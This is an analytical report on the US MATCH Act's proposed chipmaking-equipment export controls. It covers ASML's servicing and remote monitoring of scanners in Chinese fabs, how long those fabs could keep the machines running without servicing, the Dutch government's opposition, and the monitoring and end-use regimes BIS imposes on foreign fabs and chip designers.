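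The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy departments agreed. They would have to certify that an ally was taking concrete steps towards equivalent controls, and explain how they would stop Chinese fabs from stockpiling machines in the meantime. If an ally adopted the controls later, the United States could withdraw its own. If the ally then weakened them, the United States would have 60 days to restore its own, so US officials would have to keep monitoring how allies handle licence applications.

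The whole act would expire after five years. Agency decisions under it would be exempt from most court review, as they already are under US export control law. It would therefore be hard for a toolmaker to challenge the new rules in an American court, or for the bill's supporters to sue an administration that failed to issue them.

### What changed between April and December

Baumgartner softened the bill within weeks. His substitute for an April 22 committee session, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gave allies more time and replaced flat refusal of export licences with a presumption of denial. In June he proposed adding a similar version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes.

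| Clause | Bill of April 2 | Amendment of June |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to export | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Immersion DUV machines | Named, every model | Covered through entries in the existing US control list |
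| Facilities of named Chinese companies | Also former facilities, affiliates and research partners | Only companies already under specified US controls, and Chinese toolmakers |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The change to servicing matters most for monitoring. If a company needs a licence to service a machine and the government doesn't always refuse, officials can attach conditions to the licence. They might let ASML repair a scanner only if the fab showed what it was using the scanner to print. The June version may leave little room for such conditions, because one clause calls for reviewing servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports.

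The later versions also explain how the United States could act against an uncooperative ally. BIS could restrict the end use of essential American components, remove licence exemptions that allied countries now have, or apply General Prohibition 10. It would also write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to explain the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. BIS could already use most of these measures against ASML, but the bill would require it to use them.

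Another clause in the June version protects American toolmakers by barring the agencies from using the extension in a way that harms "the technology leadership of United States companies" compared with companies from allied countries. This suggests that the sponsors cared about commercial fairness as well as Chinese military power.

On December 8, 2026, congressional leaders released the negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), it combines the version the committee reported in June with the one the House passed in July. It was uncertain until late whether the bill would include the MATCH Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures only on December 3, according to Political Wire's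 *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Hours before the release, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) still reported a possible delay.

The December text restores the shorter deadline. The South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo (2026), carrying a Yonhap account, reported that the Commerce Department would have 150 days to issue the rules, and that the United States would extend its controls to the equipment of allies that did not follow. The list names immersion DUV machines and advanced machines for hybrid bonding and thermocompression bonding, two ways of joining chips that makers of stacked memory and advanced packages use. The text keeps the exception for existing foreign-owned fabs, which should protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs in China from the new countrywide controls.

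The law would also cover bonding machines, so in the Netherlands it would affect Besi, a leading supplier of hybrid bonding equipment, as well as ASML. South Korea's Hanmi is a major supplier of thermocompression bonders, so the South Korean government might also have to adopt matching controls.

How much softer the December text is than the April bill depends on its scope. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the new text was weaker but would still forbid the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). That is much narrower than the April bill, which covered nearly everything on the US control list for chipmaking equipment unless the agencies removed it.

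Servicing is still at issue. Boero (2026) wrote on December 9, in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*, that the MATCH Act threatened the maintenance of ASML's machines in China as well as new sales.

The same defence bill contains two measures about finished chips, including a requirement to help verify where exported AI chips are. On December 9 the bill still needed House and Senate votes and the president's signature. The House could vote that week. If the president signed it on December 31, the equipment rules would be due at the end of May 2027.

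### The dispute with the Netherlands

The Dutch government has publicly opposed the MATCH Act. In November it told Politico that the act's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). According to IO+, it objects over both sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (*Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). A ban on selling and servicing machines in China could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, IO+ reported in October (*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026).

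The Dutch parliament warned Congress in a letter in early December that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This could happen in two ways. ASML funds its research from sales, so losing sales could leave it less to spend on research, and a Chinese fab that can't buy or maintain a foreign scanner has a strong incentive to help a Chinese toolmaker improve its scanners. ASML also opposes the act and fears knock-on effects throughout the chip industry, Boero reported.

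By December 9, Dutch ministers and members of parliament were lobbying in Washington with help from European allies, according to The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026). Japan would face the same choice as the Netherlands, because Nikon makes immersion machines and Tokyo Electron has developed a cryogenic etcher of the kind on the April list.

Supporters of the act answer that the present arrangement unfairly deprives American toolmakers of business and still lets China get the machines, because Chinese fabs buy from Dutch and Japanese companies what American companies may not sell them. In *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), FDD Action, an American advocacy group that endorsed the bill, calls this an "allied gap". Baumgartner told Reuters that the act would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing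 equipment" out of China.

The supporters' fairness argument is good for etching and deposition machines, where American, Japanese and European companies compete for the same customers. It is much weaker for immersion lithography scanners, because no American company makes them. If these scanners were banned, ASML and Nikon would lose their Chinese sales, while no American rival would lose comparable sales.

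The sponsors can argue that the bill respects allies' sovereignty because an ally that adopts equivalent controls keeps its own licensing system and the United States withdraws, much as it did in 2024, when the Dutch took over licensing for two older immersion models. But the ally can choose only which government refuses the licence. The Dutch could still approve sales under the 2024 arrangement, while the April bill would have required them to refuse nearly all sales of immersion machines to China and to stop maintaining the machines in many Chinese fabs.

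The strategic disagreement is about how quickly Chinese toolmakers could produce a good immersion scanner. If they need many years, a ban gains time, mostly at ASML's expense. If they are already close, the Dutch parliament is right that a ban would mainly give them customers. The bill's test is whether a country of concern already makes a comparable machine in high volume, not how soon it might.

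The act could also become law and have little effect. Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament that it was uncertain what the Trump administration would do with it, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). ASML has an interest in playing down the danger to its business, but the earlier drafts give his doubt some support. They let the agencies decide whether an ally's controls have "the same practical effect" as America's, and a friendly administration could accept modest controls as equivalent.

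### The Soviet pipeline of 1982

The United States tried something similar in 1982 and backed down within five months. In December 1981, after the Polish government imposed martial law, President Reagan stopped American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. His main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European manufacturers had contracts to supply its turbines and compressors, many of which were based on General Electric technology. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence.

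European governments told their companies to ignore the American measures. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its compressors. Britain used a 1980 law on foreign interference in trade to forbid several companies from complying. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, told Washington that the measures violated international law. The United States issued denial orders against some of the companies that shipped equipment, which hurt them but did not stop the project. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, after the allies agreed to study common policies on trade with the Soviet bloc.

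Because of the embargo, Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, refused to deliver seismic equipment ordered for the Soviet Union. In September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered it to deliver, finding that international law gave the United States no authority over the sale. ASML could not simply rely on this precedent, because the American claim over Sensor rested mainly on its ownership, while a claim over a scanner would rest on the American parts and technology in it. Still, the ruling suggests that a Dutch judge might not accept an American licence requirement as a reason to break a contract.

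In both cases, the United States claimed authority over an ally's exports on the basis of American technology, and the ally saw this as an intrusion on its sovereignty. The MATCH Act would also disrupt existing agreements, because a servicing ban would affect machines that ASML has sold and promised to maintain.

The 1982 pipeline dispute is less useful for predicting who would give way. The Europeans wanted the gas and thought the American policy was mistaken from the start. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China for seven years and restricted immersion machines, so it shares at least part of the American aim. The European companies also depended less on continuing American supplies than ASML, which needs American parts for as long as it builds scanners. Several had received General Electric parts before the ban, and Alsthom-Atlantique in France could make the crucial turbine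 rotors itself.

Reagan could also end his sanctions on his own. A law would be harder to reverse, since Congress would have to repeal it or let it expire. A president could enforce it weakly, but the Dutch could not count on that.

Europe now has a legal response that it lacked in 1982. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American laws, and the European Commission can add new ones to the list. It did so in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran. The French energy company Total withdrew from a large Iranian gas project anyway, because it depended on American banks and investors. ASML would have similar reasons to obey Washington, even if the Commission added the relevant American laws to the list.

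## What can a toolmaker see and stop after a machine is delivered?

A Chinese fab that owns an immersion machine still relies on ASML's servicing to keep it running. Servicing brings ASML's engineers into the fab and sends some of the machine's data out. A government could use this access to monitor the fab, or it could forbid servicing and wait for the machine to fail.

### Keeping a scanner running

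ASML employs around 10,000 people in customer support, according to its *Customer support* web page. An idle machine can cost a fab thousands of euros a minute, so ASML stores spare parts near its customers and meets more than 99% of requests within 24 hours.

ASML and Tokyo Electron also station full-time staff at fabs, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. These engineers do preventive maintenance, replace worn parts and calibrate the machines. Calibration matters because a scanner has to print each layer of a chip almost exactly on top of the last, especially when the fab prints a layer in several passes.

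An immersion machine's light source is an excimer laser, which produces ultraviolet pulses by sending electrical discharges through a mixture of gases. The gas gradually becomes unusable and the discharges wear out the parts around it, so someone has to keep replacing both.

The machine also depends on ASML's software, which uses measurements of printed wafers to correct the settings for later exposures. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that the company's machines could not print the ever-smaller features of advanced chips without this software.

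Fabs can do some of the servicing themselves. ASML trains customers' engineers in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and some customers carry out routine maintenance under joint service contracts. ASML warns investors in its annual report that customers may do more of their own servicing or find other companies to do it.

Before 2020, chipmakers would not let anyone take a camera into the heart of a fab, according to Bits&Chips' *Trends in software development* (2020). When pandemic travel restrictions left scanners idle, they quickly dropped their objections. *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2020) describes how more than 100 ASML experts set up a way to guide people in the fabs from home. A fab can therefore manage without a visiting specialist for a while if it can still reach one remotely, but a servicing ban would stop the remote help too. This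 also suggests that fabs will give up some secrecy to keep their machines running, at least to a supplier they trust.

### What data leave the fab

ASML connects to its machines through secureWISE, a remote-access product sold by the American software company PDF Solutions. In *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, a presentation at a PDF Solutions conference, ASML engineer Gerhardt (2025) said that ASML had used secureWISE since 2005 and that it supports all of ASML's equipment. Abegglen (2025) counted more than 300 connected manufacturing sites and more than 100 equipment makers on the network. Neither presentation names the sites, so it is unclear how many are Chinese fabs.

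*secureWISE & Cybersecurity in Semi*, a presentation for PDF Solutions (Swanson, 2025), shows how data travel from a machine to its toolmaker. The machine sits on the fab's isolated production network and passes files to a secureWISE server between two firewalls inside the fab. The server then sends the files to the toolmaker over a private network.

The fab's staff administer this server. They can separately allow or refuse remote viewing of the machine's screen, remote control and file transfers. They can also require someone at the machine to approve each session, limit transfers to certain folders, and check a log of the toolmaker's actions. The toolmaker can send only commands from an approved list. Swanson describes these commands as "generally passive", mostly diagnostics and status checks.

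Within these limits, ASML monitors its machines' performance around the clock, downloads data on a schedule and tries to predict failures, according to Gerhardt. PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* says that toolmakers can collect log files from all their machines every day, and that fabs can control access to their process data and recipes (the settings a machine uses for a particular product).

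ASML says it can't access customers' proprietary data. This is probably true of the data a fab chooses to withhold, but engineers see some confidential information when they solve problems. In ASML's *Our business strategy*, a support engineer describes using "necessary data" while respecting that customers' information is sensitive.

ASML uses the connection to service its machines, so the connection's value for export monitoring has to be inferred. The table lists what a government might learn if it could obtain the toolmaker's records.

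| Question | What the toolmaker might have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the machine still in the fab? | Connection records and engineers' visits | A broken connection does not show where the machine went |
| How much does it run? | Log files and status reports | The fab decides which files leave |
| How many wafers does the fab process? | Counts of exposures, and perhaps of wafers started | The second count comes from the fab's own software |
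| What settings does it use? | Recipes, if the fab shares them | Fabs treat recipes as trade secrets |
| How advanced are the chips? | An estimate from settings and exposures | Other explanations may fit the same data |
| Whose chips are they, and what are they for? | Almost nothing | The machine can print without this information |

Scanner logs alone don't show how many wafers a fab has processed, because a scanner processes the same wafer many times. In an invented example, a fab's immersion scanners record 2 million passes in a year, where one pass means exposing one wafer once. That could be 200,000 wafers with 10 passes each or 50,000 wafers with 40 passes each, and the extra passes per wafer could mean that the fab is making more advanced chips. To tell the two cases apart, an inspector would also need to know how many wafers the fab started. Swanson's presentation includes a diagram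 of a possible link to the fab's production software, with "wafer starts monitoring" among its uses, but the fab would have to agree to share that figure with the toolmaker.

Even complete logs would not identify the foundry's customer. The scanner prints whatever pattern is on the mask, a plate that works like a photographic negative. A foundry uses masks for many customers on the same machine and can label each job with a code that ASML can't interpret. The logs also can't show whether a processor will end up in a commercial or military data centre, since its buyer may decide that months later.

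### Does ASML know where its machines are?

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had asked ASML executives whether an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied that one had. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, which draws on Bloomberg's account, an internal presentation listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in China.

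According to the presentation, EUV machines communicate with ASML continuously, so the company can notice interruptions or unusual activity. A customer also can't take one apart, move it and reinstall it without ASML's help. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that ASML added that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing. American officials said they had information about exports of EUV-related equipment but refused to show any evidence.

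ASML has a stake in this dispute, but its account is plausible because a working EUV machine would be very hard to hide from the only company that can maintain it. Its account of the 26 retired machines is weaker, because ASML presumably gets no data from machines that nobody runs and has to rely on other records.

ASML has not published a similar count for DUV machines, but IO+ estimates that Chinese fabs have more than 300. DUV machines also change hands more often. ASML says in its annual report that many customers sell machines they no longer need, and the company offers a relocation service. ASML probably knows where most of the immersion machines it services are, but it would have more trouble locating one whose owner has stopped requesting service.

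### Can ASML switch a machine off?

ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan, according to *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a May 2024 Bloomberg report in the Bangkok Post. The report relies on unnamed sources, who said ASML could force a shutdown as part of regular servicing and updates. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and no one has publicly demonstrated such a shutdown.

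The report concerns only EUV machines, which China does not have, so it is not evidence that ASML can disable the DUV machines in Chinese fabs. Gerhardt's presentation lists remote control of a machine, but only "upon operator approval". A fab that feared a shutdown could refuse approval or disconnect the server.

If a machine needed regular permission from ASML to keep working, such as a software key that expired every month, disconnecting it would not prevent a shutdown. ASML could in theory build such a lock into DUV machines, but there is no public evidence that it has. Adding one to machines already in China would require an update that the fab would have good reason to refuse. A known lock would also worry customers elsewhere, who might ask which government could order ASML to use it.

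ASML can stop a machine more reliably by withholding spare parts. The people who described the EUV shutdown also said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's parts. DUV machines have fewer exotic components and more alternative suppliers, so withholding parts would take longer to stop them and be less certain to work.

Withholding software can also limit what a machine does without stopping it. In December 2024 BIS restricted software that would let ordinary DUV machines make the repeated printing passes that advanced chips require, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools to do this.

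### When the American engineers left

The closest thing to a test of a servicing ban began in October 2022. Within days of the new American rules, KLA and Lam Research suspended support for machines at YMTC, a memory-chip maker in Wuhan, and withdrew their on-site staff, the Wall Street Journal reported. They also stopped installing new machines. ASML withdrew only its American staff, so its other engineers could continue.

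YMTC clearly suffered, reportedly cutting about a tenth of its workforce in early 2023. The market research firm TrendForce had warned that it might have to leave the market for its main type of memory by 2024. But state-backed investors put about $7 billion into the company, and it began replacing American machines with Chinese ones. TechInsights found one of its 232-layer memory chips, among the most advanced of their kind, in a drive that went on sale in mid-2023. By early 2025 the company was selling chips with about 270 layers.

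SMIC also kept making advanced chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made using older ASML scanners and equipment from two American suppliers, according to the Bloomberg report in the Bangkok Post. The phone went on sale about ten months after the American engineers left.

These products prove that production continued, but not how much output the fabs lost. No public figures show how many machines stopped, how long repairs took or how many more chips were defective. YMTC lost access to new American equipment at the same time, and BIS added it to the Entity List that December, so its difficulties did not come from the lack of servicing alone.

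The test also didn't cover the most important machines, because ASML has continued to service its scanners. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese toolmakers are already at or near the required level in etching and deposition, but not in lithography. YMTC's recovery therefore doesn't show that a fab could replace ASML's servicing just as well.

### How long would immersion machines last without ASML?

Estimates of how long the machines would work without servicing range from months to many years. In 2024, when the Dutch government seemed likely to restrict servicing, Evertiq reported that the affected machines would become inoperable from 2025. Servicing continued, so this prediction wasn't tested. ChinaTalk cites experts who think that Chinese fabs' Dutch and Japanese machines would all stop within a year of a servicing ban. The American Enterprise Institute argues that immersion machines need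 specialised maintenance about every six months, and that with servicing China's machines could run indefinitely.

None of these figures comes from watching immersion machines run without support. A machine that needs maintenance every six months may keep running for longer than that without it. It may become less accurate before it stops, and a scanner that can no longer align the repeated passes of a 7-nanometre chip may still be good enough for car chips. A ban might therefore end advanced production on a machine well before the machine failed.

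The best measured figure on how long machines last is in ASML's annual report, which states that about 95% of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. But most of them have had access to ASML's support. To keep its PAS 5500 machines from the 1990s running, ASML has had to redesign obsolete electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts of its own product. A Chinese company would have to do similar work on a more complicated machine, without ASML's records.

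ChinaTalk makes a good case that Chinese fabs would not run out of engineers if foreign toolmakers left. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and toolmakers often use local subcontractors. The fabs could hire these people, who already know the machines, at higher salaries. However, the engineers would lose access to ASML's specialists and software, and some specialised jobs require staff from the Netherlands or elsewhere.

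Parts are the harder problem. It is unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers to a fab that ASML was not allowed to serve. Beijing RSLaser might replace some of those lasers, and ChinaTalk describes a large market in unofficial parts, some based on leaked designs. The optics would be harder to replace because the German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of lenses. ChinaTalk concludes that nobody knows how the supply of parts would work out.

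Fabs could also keep some machines running by taking parts from broken ones. Suppose China has 300 immersion machines, each with five essential modules, and 20% of each type of module fail every year with no replacements. If fabs never swap modules, a machine survives a year only if all five keep working, a probability of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. About 98 machines would be running after one year and 11 after three. If fabs could swap modules perfectly between machines, they would be limited only by the number of working modules of each type, and could keep 240 machines running after one year and about 154 after three.

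These failure rates are invented, and real swapping would be much less efficient, since rival fabs might not cooperate and every moved module needs recalibration. Still, the same failure rates lead to either a collapse within a year or a slow decline, depending only on how well fabs share parts. A fleet of several hundred machines would probably decline unevenly, with the best parts going to the fabs that make the most advanced chips. Claims that everything would stop within a year look too confident, as do claims that local engineers could keep the whole fleet at its present accuracy.

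### Stopping servicing also ends the view

If a government bans servicing in order to damage a fab, it also loses the information the toolmaker could give it about that fab. ASML's engineers would leave, the remote connection would end, and the fab would stop requesting parts. Those requests are informative because a fab that wears out its lasers quickly is probably running its scanners hard. A ban like the one in the April version of the MATCH Act would therefore weaken monitoring of the fabs that concern Washington most. American toolmakers already lost the ability to see inside advanced Chinese fabs in 2022, so the remaining Dutch and Japanese engineers are a more valuable source of information.

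Supporters of a ban can reply that this visibility into fabs has achieved little so far. ASML and Tokyo Electron service machines in fabs that are widely known to make advanced chips, and production has continued. Information helps only if a government receives it and is willing to act on it. At present a toolmaker collects data to keep machines running, and its contract with the fab probably limits what it may pass on. Many of its engineers in China are Chinese citizens, who could be prosecuted under the country's counter-espionage law if they reported on a fab to a foreign government.

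The Dutch government could instead attach conditions to servicing licences. Before approving a new laser, it might require the fab to keep the machine connected, share exposure counts and wafer starts, and return the old laser. ASML already handles most of this information or could collect it through its existing connection. The fab could still falsify its wafer starts, so inspectors would have to compare them with other records, such as purchases of blank wafers. The fab would eventually need another laser, so the government would have a regular opportunity to check compliance.

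A drawback of conditional servicing is that every repair also helps the fab make chips. If a government is confident that a fab is making chips for a forbidden customer, more data may not justify letting it produce for another year. The case for monitoring is stronger when the government doesn't know what a fab is making, for instance when the same scanners could be printing either 28-nanometre or 7-nanometre chips.

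A government that starts with conditional servicing can still ban servicing if the fab cheats, but switching from a ban to conditional servicing would be harder. Under a ban, the fab would train its own engineers and find other sources of parts, so an offer to resume servicing would be worth less to it. If ASML did return, it would find machines with unfamiliar parts and no reliable record of what they had printed during the ban.

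## What monitoring have chipmakers and chip designers had to accept in return for supply?

*Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) created the US validated end user programme, under which BIS approves buyers in advance. Suppliers can ship eligible goods to an approved buyer without a separate licence for each order. In return, the buyer accepts limits on how it uses the goods and lets US officials inspect. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC supplied their fabs in China on these terms until the end of 2025, when BIS moved them to annual licences. BIS also visits individual buyers, and since January 2025 it has made foundries check the companies that order advanced chips from them.

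| Arrangement | Who monitors | What BIS receives | Who may inspect | If the buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated end user (fabs) | BIS, with the State, Defense and Energy departments | Yearly reports on re-exported goods, and notice of important changes at the fab | US officials, on site | It loses the status, and its suppliers need licences |
| Annual licence (fabs) | BIS | A request listing a year's restricted equipment, parts and materials | Licence terms are not public | BIS can withhold the next licence |
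| End-use check (any foreign buyer) | BIS officers | The officer's findings | BIS officers, if the host government agrees | BIS may put the buyer on a restricted list |
| Foundry rule (chip designers) | The foundry and the packaging company | Quarterly reports on some designers | Mainly the foundry, through its own checks | The foundry needs a licence to ship the chips |

### What a validated end user agrees to

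A fab that wants the status gives BIS a list of the goods it expects to receive. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments then reviews its export record, its plans for new technology and its relationships with other companies. All members must agree to approve a fab, but a majority can remove one, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rules, *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*.

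Under the BIS regulations, an approved fab in China may use the goods only for civilian purposes and only at a site it controls. It can't resell or move a machine without permission, and it must promptly report any important change to the information in its application. It must also let US officials inspect its records, on site if they ask. BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) also lists a requirement that the US government approve the fab's customers in advance. This covers something a toolmaker can't observe, since a scanner's logs don't show whose chips it is printing.

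The routine reports are much narrower. Companies that re-export goods to an approved fab report the items, quantities and values to BIS once a year. The regulations don't require the fab to send regular figures on its output, so BIS would have to learn about production from customer approvals, records and visits. There seems to be no public account of how often officials visited. Data centres with a similar status must report twice a year on the goods they hold, and some must also list their customers.

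Two Chinese-owned foundries, SMIC and Hua Hong NEC, also accepted this bargain and were among the first five companies BIS approved, in October 2007. Relations between the US and Chinese governments were much better then, and BIS later put SMIC on the Entity List, in 2020. But the case shows that a Chinese chipmaker may agree to American oversight if it wants the machines and its government doesn't forbid it.

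### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC lose their status

After the October 2022 controls, the three companies first kept their Chinese fabs supplied under one-year authorisations. The Korean companies got a longer-lasting arrangement in October 2023. Under the terms in the Federal Register (2023), Samsung's fab in Xi'an could receive anything under US jurisdiction that it needed to make NAND, the memory used for storage, except EUV equipment. SK Hynix's fab in Wuxi got the same terms for DRAM, a computer's working memory. The NAND fab in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel already had the status under Intel's name. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC described the authorisation for its Nanjing fab as permanent but warned investors that the US government might still end it.

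On August 29, 2025, the US government removed the Samsung fab and both SK Hynix fabs from the validated end-user programme, effective December 31, through BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). TSMC received a similar notice for Nanjing, The Japan Times (2025) reported.

BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) explained the decision as a matter of fairness, because no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. It did not accuse the companies of breaking any condition. It said BIS would license what the fabs needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade.

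This is a bad precedent for future bargains over monitoring. A fab accepts inspection partly because it expects to keep its supply if it behaves well, and these fabs lost a permanent authorisation without any public finding that they had misbehaved. They didn't lose the supply itself, so the damage to the credibility of American promises is probably limited. But another fab would have reason to ask how long its own deal would last.

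The companies had argued that the old system already gave Washington plenty of control. According to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Weighs Annual China Chip Supply Approvals for Samsung, Hynix*, it let US officials demand information about particular shipments and block any they considered risky. A South Korean trade official said that Washington was worried about technology leaking and equipment reaching Chinese firms. US officials wanted to see more of what the fabs were receiving and to approve it before shipment.

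### Annual licences and the negotiations for 2027

BIS expected the change to produce about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. To avoid this, it proposed a single licence for each site, covering a year's supply. A fab would have to list exact quantities of equipment, parts and materials, whereas under the old system it had estimated what it would need, with no end date. The companies objected that nobody can predict which parts will break over twelve months, and they feared that BIS would be slow to approve an urgent replacement. A US official answered that the government can issue licences quickly when it has to.

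Washington granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to ship chipmaking tools to China in 2026 (Reuters, in The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). Cao (2025) reported in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* that TSMC received an annual licence for Nanjing, so its American suppliers don't have to apply separately.

The new system gives BIS better information about what enters a fab. It also gives BIS a stronger position every December, because an annual licence ends unless officials renew it, whereas withdrawing the old status took a committee vote and a published rule. The public descriptions include nothing about new reporting on what the fabs make, so the companies may have accepted tighter limits on supply without much more monitoring of how they use what they receive.

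It is also unclear how firmly BIS has held to its ban on upgrades. By August 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix were spending more on upgrading their NAND lines in China, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). In October, Samsung told Reuters that it was modernising in close cooperation with Washington (relayed by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 2026). BIS may have approved some of this equipment despite its earlier statement, or the companies may have bought machines that don't need an American licence.

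SK Hynix had less success in Dalian. Its American subsidiary Solidigm wanted to fill empty space in the fab with new equipment, and argued that the extra income would help pay for two NAND fabs in New York State costing about $45 billion. Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, still opposed sending more American machines to China to upgrade or expand fabs. The two sides were negotiating separately over a 2027 licence to keep Dalian's existing lines running.

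Reuters reported on December 4 that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan because permission for Dalian was taking too long, according to Kwon Seo-ah (2026) of iNews24. Solidigm says only that it has made no firm decision. Kwon reported on December 9 that neither Samsung nor SK Hynix had yet received permission to bring in equipment for 2027.

These talks have shifted partly away from monitoring. Solidigm offered to invest in the United States in exchange for more supply, and Washington could use the same licences to press South Korea on other matters.

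### Why American inspectors need Beijing's consent

BIS posts export control officers abroad to carry out end-use checks. An officer visits the buyer, checks the goods against the export documents and asks how the buyer is using the goods. In China, the Ministry of Commerce has to agree to each visit, and its staff arrange it and normally attend. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the US Commerce Department had no specific agreement with China for on-site reviews of companies in the validated end-user programme.

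For years the ministry could delay a check at little cost to the company concerned. BIS changed this in October 2022 with a policy that set two deadlines:

1. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS asks for it, BIS starts to put the company on the Unverified List. Exporters then can't use licence exceptions for that company, and they need a signed statement from it even for goods that require no licence.
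2. If the government prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List.

BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that same month, including the memory maker YMTC. The ministry then allowed more visits. BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the list in December 2022, after completing checks with the ministry's help, and another 27 in August 2023. It carried out the threat against nine Russian organisations, moving them to the Entity List when Russia continued to prevent checks. BIS also added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, but it cited the risk that YMTC would supply Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision, not a blocked visit.

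This is the best evidence that a threat to supply can get American inspectors into Chinese premises. The demand was clear, the deadline was short, and a company could get off the list by accepting a visit. But these companies still had access to American goods and wanted to keep it, while a fab already on the Entity List has much less to lose by refusing.

Officers also learn less from these visits than they would from continuous monitoring. The buyer knows when the officer is coming and, under the two deadlines, might have months to prepare. The officer can find a machine and match its serial number to the licence, but would need production records to tell what the fab was making with it.

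BIS can do more where the local police help. In June 2025, its agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed, a company that had bought Nvidia chips, and interviewed its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). BIS had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Even with a cooperative government, the visit came at least five months after the investigation began in 2024. The Justice Department's criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

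### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, but it could still make chips for other Chinese designers if the chips and the customer were within American limits. One was Sophgo, which specialises in AI chips. In autumn 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die (a single piece of silicon cut from a finished wafer) made by TSMC. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, according to Reuters' sources, as reported in the South China Morning Post.

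TSMC reported the matter to the US Commerce Department. It did so after receiving a suspicious order for something resembling Huawei's processor, according to Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. TSMC may therefore have noticed part of the problem itself, but only after it had made many dies. It suspended shipments to Sophgo. That November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer that could be used for AI, according to the Reuters report *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2025). BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

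Unnamed government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the Ascend 910B and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. CSIS wrote that Huawei had ordered them through shell companies. The officials' figure is uncertain, but that many dies would be enough for up to a million of Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, which uses two. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several 910C samples, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), so Huawei was apparently still using its stock about a year after TSMC cut off Sophgo.

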